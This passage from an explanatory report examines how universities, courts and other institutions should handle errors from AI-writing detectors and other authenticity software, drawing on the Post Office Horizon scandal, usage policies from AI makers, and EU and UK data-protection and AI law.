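A client is free to hire someone else and doesn't owe every unsuccessful writer a chance to respond, but this one could have asked McGraw for the file's editing history or talked to her about the sample for ten minutes. That would also have helped the client, who would not want to lose the better writer because her work was wrongly flagged as AI-written.

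A magazine with thousands of submissions cannot do this for everybody. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that it received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021, and that the number had doubled by February 2023, when he temporarily stopped accepting them. He thinks a suspicious submission should end in "rejection, not an accusation". This protects a writer's reputation, but she cannot correct a mistake she never hears about. McGraw did hear about the mistake in her case, and she now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas in the hope that her writing will look human.

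### Is this too slow for mass cheating?

Universities can reply that they have too many cases to do all this. *The procedures of investigating academic misconduct*, a study of staff who investigate students at a British university, says that misconduct has reached unprecedented levels. ACU blamed its delays on the volume of referrals and a shortage of staff. A procedure doesn't protect anyone if staff have no time to follow it, and honest students also lose out if others get good degrees with work they did not do.

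But much of the delay comes from sending weak cases into a formal process. In the earlier example, a tool flags 990 out of 10,000 essays. If a full investigation takes six hours of staff time, investigating them all would take 5,940 hours. If lecturers first spent half an hour on each flagged essay, looking at any drafts and talking to the student, and referred only a quarter for full investigation, the total would fall to about 2,000 hours. Hingham's staff showed their evidence, held their interviews and met the parents within three days.

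The penalty also affects how much procedure a case needs. James Brusseau, a philosopher at Pace University who studies AI in higher education, told Newsday that if a suspected student only has to redo the work under supervision, a falsely accused one will do well and "things will be fine". Newby had offered to rewrite his essay. For this to work, redoing the work must not count as an offence on the student's record. Adelphi called its workshop "nondisciplinary", but counted the case as a first violation that would make the next one much more serious. The supervised task also has to suit the student. Newby worked on his essays for hours with tutors, so a timed rewrite alone could have made an honest student look like a cheat.

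Universities could instead change how they assess students, so that fewer marks depend on guessing who wrote something. Some lecturers now have students write in class with pen and paper or give presentations. The University of Sydney has a "two-lane" system, which permits AI in certain assessments. Danny Liu, who helped develop it, told Bergin that the aim is to verify "whether a student is learning, not whether they're cheating".

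A ten-minute conversation about each of the 10,000 essays would take about 1,670 hours, less than the shortened investigations above. The conversations would include students whose AI-written essays the detector had missed, and nobody would have to be accused first. A student who had studied a chatbot's essay thoroughly might still pass, though she would at least have learned the material. Brusseau says an AI tool can now run such oral exams, but a university would have to check how accurately it judges students, including those who are nervous or have an accent.

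Universities cannot supervise all student work. Students cannot write a dissertation in an exam room, and a course that teaches long research projects has to let them work alone for months. A university can hold regular meetings with each student during that time, so that her supervisor sees directly how the argument develops.

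## Record errors, disclose them and be ready to stop: the Post Office and Horizon

An appeal can correct one wrong decision, but the institution may have made the same mistake in many cases where nobody appealed. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts relied on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, to convict hundreds of local postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting. In many cases no money was missing. The Post Office had the files on all these people, but it treated each of them as another dishonest person.

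### Shortfalls that did not exist

*Sub-postmasters* are self-employed people who run post office branches, often inside a shop. Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied, recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the sub-postmaster counted less than that, she had a shortfall, and the Post Office expected her to pay the difference.

Suppose a branch has £20,000 in its safe and receives a delivery of £5,000. If a fault makes the software record the delivery twice, the accounts show £30,000 and the safe holds £25,000. The sub-postmaster will appear to be £5,000 short however often she counts the notes. She might spot the duplicate among thousands of entries, but only Fujitsu had the technical records that could show why it was there.

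Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that thousands lost their livelihoods after repaying unexplained losses. Others needed to keep their branches open, so they signed accounts stating that the money was there, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. In these cases, a software error had led an honest person to do something the Post Office could prosecute. The Post Office was both the supposed victim and the investigator, and it brought many of these prosecutions itself.

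A public inquiry led by a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It put the number of people prosecuted and convicted at about 1,000, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. Another 50 to 60 people were prosecuted but not convicted, and about 236 of all those prosecuted went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Some reports give about 700 convictions, probably because they count only the cases the Post Office brought itself. On the inquiry's figures, about 95 per cent of prosecutions succeeded, so the courts did very little to filter out the software's errors.

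Fifty-nine people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide because of Horizon or the Post Office, and ten of them had attempted it. Williams found "a real possibility" that Horizon had contributed to 13 deaths by suicide. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation when the volume was published, ten times the number the courts had convicted.

### What the Post Office and Fujitsu knew

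Williams found that Fujitsu employees knew of bugs, errors and defects in Horizon, and that managers at both Fujitsu and the Post Office "maintained a fiction" that its data was accurate. Press accounts differ on how much the Post Office knew. The Independent reports that some senior people there knew the original version could make mistakes, and that some employees knew of bugs in the version that replaced it in 2010. City AM reports that officials "should have known". The difference matters a great deal for criminal blame, but on either account the Post Office could have obtained the information.

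The inquiry has yet to publish its conclusions on who was responsible. In December 2026, UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, relaying a BBC report, gave early 2027 as the expected date of the final report. The police are concentrating on 15 suspects and have interviewed 12 of them under caution, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. The police hope to have their files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028.

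Sub-postmasters worked alone and had no easy way to compare their experiences. Many have said that when they rang the Post Office's helpline, staff told them that nobody else had the problem. A sub-postmaster who believed this would suspect her own arithmetic or her assistants before the computer. If she denied stealing, her denial carried little weight, because a thief would deny it too. Hundreds of similar denials from people who had never met should have carried much more weight, but only the Post Office could see them together.

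That changed when 555 sub-postmasters sued as a group, which let them share the cost of lawyers and experts. They obtained Fujitsu's records of known errors. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Post Office had already agreed to pay the group £58 million, most of which went on legal fees.

### The presumption that the computer was right

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, and that it had either been working properly or had no fault that affected the record.

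The Post Office had asked for the change. Law Gazette reports that in July 1995 the head of the Post Office's criminal law division wrote to the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, that section 69 was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". The letter said the Post Office might need computerised accounts to prosecute sub-postmasters and proposed a presumption that the machine was in working order. The commission recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament's repeal took effect in 2000. The commission was already studying the question, so the letter may have made little difference.

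In theory, the accused can rebut the presumption quite easily. EWI's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a notice from a professional body for expert witnesses, says the accused has to show that the software *may* not have been working correctly. The side relying on the software must then prove that it was. But a sub-postmaster needed the error logs to show even this, and she could hardly tell a court which logs to order without having seen them. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), from a legal research institute in London, says courts often refuse such orders and argues that the defence needs more resources to challenge claims of reliability.

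### Would a different rule have helped?

Critics want the side that relies on software to disclose the software's known faults or prove that it is reliable. In the Ministry of Justice's January 2025 press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the government answered that the Horizon convictions were due to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that no change to the presumption would stop people misleading a court. It also warned that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow down trials.

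The first answer is partly right. Section 69 would not have stopped a witness from falsely stating that Horizon was sound, and courts required little proof under it. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills had been working. But a duty to disclose faults would have forced somebody at the Post Office to ask Fujitsu what faults Horizon had and to sign the answer. The defence could then have questioned that person in court. Under the presumption, the Post Office could say nothing about Horizon's reliability until a defendant found a reason to doubt it. The ministry accepts that a change could better equip defendants to challenge computer evidence.

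Delay is a more serious worry because almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, as the government told the House of Lords in April 2024. Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for tighter regulation of technology, replied that evidence so widespread should not be above the law, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that publishes parliamentary debates. Her reply explains why the rule matters but doesn't resolve the worry about slower trials.

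A proposal from March 2026 deals with delay more directly. The court would have to be satisfied that computer evidence was reliable only if someone challenged it and the court thought that a challenge could be reasonable. Most defendants have no reason to dispute the time on a text message, so the extra work would arise mainly in cases like those of the sub-postmasters. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for them, added that France, Germany and India demand more proof than England and that their criminal courts have not "ground to a halt". He was relying on a short summary in a minister's letter, which does not show how strictly judges in those countries apply the rules.

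Deciding which evidence a new rule should cover is also hard. The ministry proposed to include evidence that software generates and exclude evidence that a device "merely captured or recorded", such as text messages, photographs and breath-test readings. Sam De Silva, a technology lawyer, told Law Gazette that even an apparently simple device may contain a layer of software. The ministry's definition would probably cover a face match or a detector's score, but it would exclude a phone's photograph, even if the phone had heavily processed it.

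An authenticity tool can make errors even when it is working properly. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent will flag one honest essay in a hundred while working as its maker intended. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that section 69 and the presumption are both outdated for systems that give probabilities, including the biometric tools that police use to identify suspects. A court or disciplinary panel needs to know the tool's error rate on similar material, which a certificate of good working order would not provide.

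### What followed the 2025 call for evidence

The ministry's press release announced a twelve-week call for evidence, which closed in April 2025. By February 2026 the government had still not changed the rule, and Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would bring back section 69. She complained that the ministry was taking too long (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The legal charity JUSTICE supported her in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), which argued that AI and deepfakes make the reform more important. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the debate.

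In March Chakrabarti returned with the narrower proposal. By then Lord Arbuthnot had met the minister, Baroness Levitt, and got the impression that she wanted to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, rather than through an Act. He thought this might be right but, according to Parallel Parliament, objected that it would leave the presumption in place and asked whether the civil courts' rules would change too. Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment as well, trusting the minister to continue the work. In September 2026 the Ministry of Justice's page for *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) still listed the call for evidence as closed and gave no outcome.

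The government has been changing disclosure, the part of the process it blames for the Horizon convictions. The Home Office's July 2026 statement *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* says police will use AI to sort and summarise files that officers now review by hand. An average fraud case contains more than four million documents. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take one officer over 33,000 hours, so some automation seems unavoidable. But if the software overlooks an error log, the defence may never learn that the log exists. Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process* quotes a criminal lawyer, Rebecca Smart, who fears a "computer says no" culture unless it is clear who is accountable. Police could test the software with planted documents, as managers can test reviewers with planted cases.

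### Keep a log that can reveal errors

A university, bank or police force can record its own mistakes without waiting for Parliament. It should log every flag, with the date, the kind of material, the tool's version and threshold, and the reviewer's decision and reasons. It should also record how many items the tool checked, because nobody can calculate a false positive rate from flags alone.

The outcome needs more than two categories. The invented log below covers 200 flagged essays.

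| Outcome | Cases | Was the flag right? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence confirmed misconduct | 60 | Yes |
| The student showed that she wrote the essay | 20 | No |
| The university dropped the case for lack of evidence | 50 | Unknown |
| The student accepted a penalty without contesting it | 70 | Unknown |

A manager who treats every flag as correct unless someone disproved it will report that the tool is right 90 per cent of the time. Among the 80 cases with a known answer, it was right 75 per cent of the time. If all the unknown cases were mistakes, the overall figure would be 30 per cent. The Post Office could have counted every repayment as a confirmed loss in the same way, although some people repaid money they had never owed, because they were afraid of prosecution.

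The institution should require the maker to report faults, and should include them in the log. It should then tell anyone whose case a fault might affect, even if they haven't asked. If a detector is unreliable on short texts, a student accused over a 120-word post needs to know that before she answers the accusation.

### Read the complaints together

Suppose 15 departments of a university share 10,000 essays equally and use a detector that supposedly flags 1 per cent of honest work. Each department should expect at most about seven false flags. If ten flagged students in one department prove that they wrote their essays, the head of department may reasonably attribute it to chance, since ten or more false flags would occur about one time in seven. But if all 15 departments find ten such cases, the university has 150 proven mistakes where it expected no more than 100. The probability of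 that by chance is less than one in 100,000, so the tool is almost certainly worse than claimed on this university's essays.

One person should therefore read the complaints from every department, and it should not be the person who chose the tool. Many guilty people also complain, so a large number of bare denials proves little, but the reader can look for details that recur, such as the same course or type of file. An accused student should be able to find out how many other people have disputed a flag from the tool and how many of them succeeded, which the university can disclose without naming anyone.

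Staff should also trace each overturned case to its cause, because the cause determines who else may be affected. If the detector reacted to an assignment sheet that a lecturer had uploaded with the essay, the university should look for other essays uploaded in the same way. If someone attached the wrong file to a student's name, the university should check the rest of that batch. If staff record only "appeal upheld", they correct that student's result but not others affected by the same error.

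### Decide in advance when to stop

An institution finds it harder to admit a fault the longer it has used a tool. If the Post Office had admitted after the first conviction that Horizon was unreliable, it would have had to apologise to one person, but after several hundred the same admission would have put every conviction in doubt and exposed it to enormous claims. Its managers therefore had more reason to defend the software as the evidence against it grew. An institution that writes down its stopping rule before it uses a tool can decide how many errors are too many before it has a reason to defend the tool.

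A university could test its detector each term on 500 essays that it knows students wrote, choosing new ones where possible, and pause the tool if it flags 11 or more. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the university should expect five flags. A detector that still has that rate would reach 11 only about once in 75 tests, while one whose rate had risen to 3 per cent would do so almost nine times in ten. With only 50 essays, a rise from 1 to 3 per cent would mean one or two flags instead of none or one, which the university could easily miss.

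The institution should pause its use of the tool after a single case of some faults, such as mixed-up files, which may have occurred in the English test cases. It should also pause if the maker refuses to disclose known faults, or changes the tool and cannot say how the change affects its error rates.

Stopping a tool also carries risks. A bank that switches off its voice check may let thieves into accounts, so it needs another way to identify callers before it pauses the check. A university can more easily do without a detector for a term, though some students will cheat undetected. The rule should name the person who can order the pause and require a fresh test before anyone turns the tool back on. While the tool is off, staff should not start new cases based on its earlier flags.

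### Reopen old cases

Once an institution finds a fault, it should search its log for every case the fault might have affected and start with the people still serving a penalty. For each case, a reviewer who had no part in the original decision should set the tool's result aside and judge whether the remaining evidence would justify the finding. Running a newer version of the detector on the essay cannot replace this review, because the newer version may have the same faults.

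The institution should correct its errors without waiting for people to apply. A 2024 Act of Parliament quashed Horizon convictions without requiring each person to appeal, and The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) puts the number quashed so far at 611. Quashing convictions as a group may have cleared a few guilty people, but reviewing hundreds of old cases one by one could have taken years. Even so, 174 people had not answered official letters asking for details of their convictions. Neil Hudgell, a lawyer for many of the victims, suggested that trauma, fear and mistrust had left them unable to deal with the letters. A university can correct a student's record first and write to her afterwards, so she benefits even if she never opens the letter.

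Compensation has been slower. By 31 January 2026 the three schemes had paid about £1.44 billion, but 2,434 people had not received full redress and 1,528 of those were still waiting for an offer. Fixed-sum offers took an average of 143 days against a target of 30, and full assessments took 450. The government expects the cost to reach £2 billion. Fujitsu had acknowledged a "moral obligation" to contribute but had paid nothing. An institution that buys an authenticity tool should settle who will pay for mistakes before any occur.

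The search should extend to other organisations and other software that may have the same problem. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions, with the Post Office's support, prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters in connection with benefit fraud. Critics say the department is reviewing those cases too slowly. There is also evidence of faults in Capture, the accounting software that some branches used before Horizon. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that convictions based on Capture were unsafe, but the Post Office was opposing appeals. Some people who used Capture may never be found because records are incomplete. An institution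 that replaces a tool should therefore keep enough of each old case to trace the person and review the decision.

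## Check the procedure against the law and the makers' terms

An institution that uses another company's AI agrees to that company's terms. In the EU and the UK, it also has legal duties when software helps it make decisions about people. An institution that breaks the terms can lose access to the tool, and one that breaks the law can face a fine or a claim for compensation, even if its decision was right.

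### What the makers require

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The ban covers anything that materially affects a person's rights, safety or access to essential services, in areas including education, employment, insurance and migration. A university therefore may not let ChatGPT fail students without human review. But the policies do not define human review, so it is unclear whether the ban would have stopped the Texas instructor who asked ChatGPT about his students' essays and then withheld their credit himself.

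Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, lists "making a determination of academic misconduct" as a high-risk use, along with deciding insurance claims, screening job applicants and determining immigration status. For these uses, someone with the training or experience to evaluate the AI's output in that field must meaningfully review its recommendation before anyone acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. The institution must also tell the person concerned that it used AI, though it need not name the model.

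An insurer may pay a claim in full on Claude's recommendation without human review, where the law permits, but a person must review any refusal or reduced payment. This protects honest customers from false positives, and the insurer bears the cost of any missed forgery. The policy also exempts internal analysis that is not the final recommendation. A lecturer who privately asks Claude about an essay has only a weak claim to that exemption if Claude's answer is her main reason for accusing the student.

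Anthropic's previous rules, set out in its *Usage policy update*, limited the high-risk requirements to output that consumers see, but the current rules apply to anyone who uses Claude for such a recommendation. According to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), an article by the law firm Marks & Clerk, a company that builds a customer-facing product on Claude may also be held responsible for what its users do with the product. A start-up selling an essay checker based on Claude should therefore write the review requirement into its contracts with universities.

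Both companies are stricter about policing. OpenAI requires its approval for law enforcement uses. Anthropic bans using its models for facial recognition or for making or suggesting a decision to investigate, charge or arrest someone. It may agree to different terms with some government customers.

Turnitin's tool is made for detection, so its terms concern how much users can rely on the result. Turnitin tells customers that the percentage "should not be used as the sole basis for action". *Using the AI Writing Report* explains that this is because the model may misidentify human writing. The company says it keeps false positives below 1 per cent of fully human documents, and that it tests each update on more than 700,000 papers from before ChatGPT. In return, it accepts that the tool will miss more AI writing. Turnitin updated its English model in October 2026, but the newest chatbots it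 lists as detectable date from March.

OpenAI released a detector for AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its "low rate of accuracy", according to a note added to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). The classifier caught 26 per cent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human-written ones. If a tenth of essays were AI-written, only about 24 per cent of its flags would have been correct. Today's leading detectors do far better, so the withdrawal is weak evidence against them, but it shows that a maker can stop offering a tool that doesn't work.

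### Do warnings change what users do?

A critic would say that warnings mainly shift the blame to the user. Turnitin's *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?* states that the final decision on misconduct "rests with the reviewer/instructor". If a university wrongly accuses a student, the company can point to that sentence, though it supplied the score that started the case. Green makes a similar complaint about rules that require people to oversee government algorithms.

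The Australian Catholic University case supports the critic's view. Landymore notes in *University Using AI to Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating With AI* that Turnitin's website warned against relying on the score alone, yet students described cases in which the university had offered no other evidence.

The scale of use also makes a warning look inadequate. Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023) reports that almost 98 per cent of institutions using Turnitin had switched on the detector by July 2023, less than four months after its launch. The detector had checked more than 65 million papers and flagged 10.3 per cent of them as containing at least 20 per cent AI writing. If the false positive rate were 1 per cent, lecturers would have to recognise up to 650,000 wrong flags, or about one flag in ten.

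In the makers' defence, Turnitin cannot interview the student, read her drafts or know what help her course allowed, so the decision ought to be made by the university, which can. An accused student can also quote a published warning, and some universities have made the warning a rule. UW-Whitewater (2026), a campus of the University of Wisconsin, tells staff that detection is one data point and that the misconduct rules require several forms of evidence, along with either documentation or a conversation with the student.

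Warnings seem to influence what universities write down, but there is little evidence that they change how staff treat individual cases. Changes to the product are harder to ignore. Since July 2024, Turnitin has shown an asterisk instead of low scores, so a lecturer never sees a score of 12 per cent and cannot use it to accuse a student.

### Universities that stopped, and some that did not

Several universities have switched Turnitin's detector off. Their reasons differ, and better software would answer only some of them.

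| University | When it stopped | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, United States | August 2023 | Turnitin did not explain which patterns it looked for; doubts that detection works |
| Waterloo, Canada | September 2025 | Unreliable tools; bias against students whose first language is not English |
| Cape Town, South Africa | October 2025 | A preference for teaching AI literacy and redesigning assessment |
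| Curtin, Australia | January 2026 | Trust and clarity; more secure and fairer assessment |

The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites studies from 2023 to 2025 to support its decision. The best detectors have since produced very few false positives in tests, which weakens the claim that these tools are unreliable, at least for unedited human prose. The objection in Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) holds up better. However accurate a tool is on average, a student can't easily dispute its score if nobody can tell her what produced it.

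Cape Town and Curtin based their decisions less on detectors' accuracy. *UCT drops use of AI detection software* (Nozulela, 2025) reports that Cape Town acted under a new framework for AI in education. Curtin University's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) presents the change as part of improving assessments. A university could have these reasons even if detectors never made a mistake. Aformeziem adds that UCLA and UC San Diego stopped using detectors in 2024, and argues that British universities should do the same.

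Other universities have kept the tool but limited what staff may do with it. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* says the tool has significant benefits but advises using it only on passages of at least 300 words. It adds that the university monitors new research. The university's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* calls a high score "a prompt for further investigation". The University of San Diego also allows detection and passes Turnitin's warning on to its staff.

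After a university switches off its central AI detector, a worried lecturer can still paste an essay into a free one, which may be less accurate. Doing so may also breach the student's privacy, a risk that Vanderbilt raised in 2023. The university therefore needs to say whether staff may use other detectors. If it keeps the central detector, it needs to check that staff follow the written limits when they handle cases.

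### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

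A rule that covers "solely" automated decisions seems easy to avoid, because an institution could have an employee click "approve". Green found such rules in 20 of the 41 oversight policies he surveyed. Courts have since made them harder to avoid in two ways.

The first ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the company treated the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant had a poor score.

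The judges wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not have got an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew the method but had formally decided nothing, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know the method.

A 2025 ruling about the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria strengthened the right to an explanation of automated decisions. A person affected by such a decision can ask which of her data the company used and how. The company must answer in terms she can understand, so a formula alone is not enough. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which weighs her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

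### Does this reach an AI detector?

The Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that a candidate's exam answers are personal data, and a student's essay should be too. A misconduct finding that leads to expulsion clearly affects the student significantly.

But the SCHUFA ruling concerned a prediction about a person's ability to pay, used to decide on a contract. A detector rates a text, but once the university reads the rating as a sign that the student cheated, it is hard to argue that the tool doesn't evaluate her. A better defence is that the university did not draw strongly on the score, because it also read her drafts, interviewed her and checked her sources.

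The ruling's logic therefore probably covers a finding that depends entirely on the score, but not a score that only leads to a conversation. No judgment described here has decided whether that logic applies to detectors. If it does, the university will usually have the duty to comply, since a detector company normally processes essays on its customers' instructions. None of the exceptions would fit easily. Automation is hard to call necessary when a person could make the decision, and a student who must agree or leave the course has not freely consented.

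A university can test how far it relies on its detector by taking, say, 50 past findings, removing the score and everything that only repeats it, and asking a new reviewer whether the remaining evidence supports each finding. If it doesn't for 40 of the 50, the detector was in effect making the decisions, regardless of the written policy.

### Token review: the Uber drivers

The second ruling dealt with human reviewers who add little to the software's answer. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that employees in its risk team had reviewed the cases, and a district court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in several of the drivers' cases and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had and had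 not talked to the drivers before dismissing them.

Employees did handle these files, so an institution has to be able to show what the reviewer knew and did, not just that her name is in the case log. A well-documented review could satisfy a court and still miss most wrong flags. The experiments described earlier address the separate question of whether review improves decisions.

### The UK's looser rule

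The UK kept Article 22 after Brexit, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation may now make most significant decisions by software alone if it tells the person about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

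The older, stricter approach still applies to sensitive data, including a face or voice that software uses to identify someone. A bank that locks a customer out solely because a voice match failed may therefore need her explicit consent or a specific legal basis. Police work has separate rules in both the UK and the EU.

For universities in England and Wales, the student complaints body may matter more in practice than data protection law, because a university could comply with the 2025 Act and still lose a complaint. Library Learning Space reports that the body's July 2025 guidance urged institutions to consider whether detectors might be biased against disabled students or those whose first language is not English. Aformeziem describes a complaint the body upheld in full, in which a university had not shown an international student the evidence before the interview or let the student offer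 mitigating evidence in writing.

### The EU AI Act

Unlike the GDPR, which regulates decisions about people, the AI Act regulates AI systems. Apart from its outright bans, its strictest rules apply to uses it classes as *high-risk*. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

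Article 14 adds a rule for *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying someone from a database without their active involvement, as in a police face search. Nobody may act on the result until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the main users of such searches, where the rule is considered disproportionate. Even where the rule applies, both people judge the same resemblance, as in the wrongful arrests.

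Another article bars police from using a search of recorded images as the only basis for a decision that legally harms someone. Like departmental rules that treat a match as only a lead, it sets no standard for how strong the other evidence must be.

| Use | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Police search a database for a suspect's face | Yes | Remote biometric identification |
| A bank checks a caller's voice against her own sample | No | The Act excludes confirming a claimed identity |
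| An immigration authority uses AI to assess evidence for a visa | Yes | The list covers the reliability of evidence in such applications |
| Software watches students for cheating in an exam | Yes | The list covers prohibited behaviour during tests |
| A lecturer runs a detector on coursework | Unclear | An essay written at home may not be a "test" |
| An employer filters job applications with a detector | Probably | The list covers filtering applications |
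| Police check a recording for signs of a deepfake | Probably | The list covers the reliability of evidence |
| An insurer checks a photograph of a dented car | No | The insurance entry covers only life and health cover |
| A newsroom checks a video | No | Not on the list |

Coursework is the hardest case. A detector may count as high-risk if its score helps to set the mark, because the list also includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes. Its maker could reply that the Act exempts tools that only do preparatory work for a human decision. That exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, so the dispute about whether a detector evaluates a text or its author would matter again. The police case is also arguable, because the European Commission's 2021 proposal named deepfake detection by police as high-risk, but the final Act dropped those words and kept the broader entry on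 evidence.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An institution in the EU cannot breach Article 14 before the relevant date, but the GDPR already applies, whether or not a use is on the high-risk list.

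### Questions for an auditor

An auditor should ask these questions about a sample of closed cases as well as the written policy, and request a document that supports each answer.

1. Whose model is inside the tool, and do that company's terms allow this use? An app may run on Claude or ChatGPT without saying so on its front page. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict police work.
2. Was the material suitable? Turnitin requires at least 300 words of continuous prose and warns that its results are unreliable for poetry, scripts, code, bullet points and tables.
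3. If someone removed the score from the file, would the finding survive? Turnitin's warning requires more than the score, and under the SCHUFA reasoning a score that settles the matter may be the decision.
4. What did the reviewer examine, and what qualified her to judge it? Uber could not answer the second part. Anthropic requires a qualified reviewer, and the AI Act will require competent overseers for high-risk systems.
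5. Could she have changed the result herself? Anthropic's terms require that authority, and the ICO's draft guidance treats it as part of meaningful involvement.
6. When did the institution tell the person that it had used AI, and did she see the result? Anthropic requires disclosure, and UK law requires information about solely automated decisions. Turnitin's report reaches students only if staff share it.
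7. Could she answer, and could someone then change the decision? Article 22 and the UK safeguards both provide for this where software alone decided.
8. Can the institution explain in plain words how the tool used her data and how much the result counted? The Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires such an explanation for automated decisions.
9. Did the tool identify her by her face or voice? If so, the auditor should ask for the legal basis and, for a database search in the EU, whether the institution will be ready to have two people confirm each match.
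10. Who decided whether the use is high-risk, and on what grounds? An institution covered by the Act has until 2 December 2027 to train its overseers and arrange to keep the system's logs, for at least six months in most cases.
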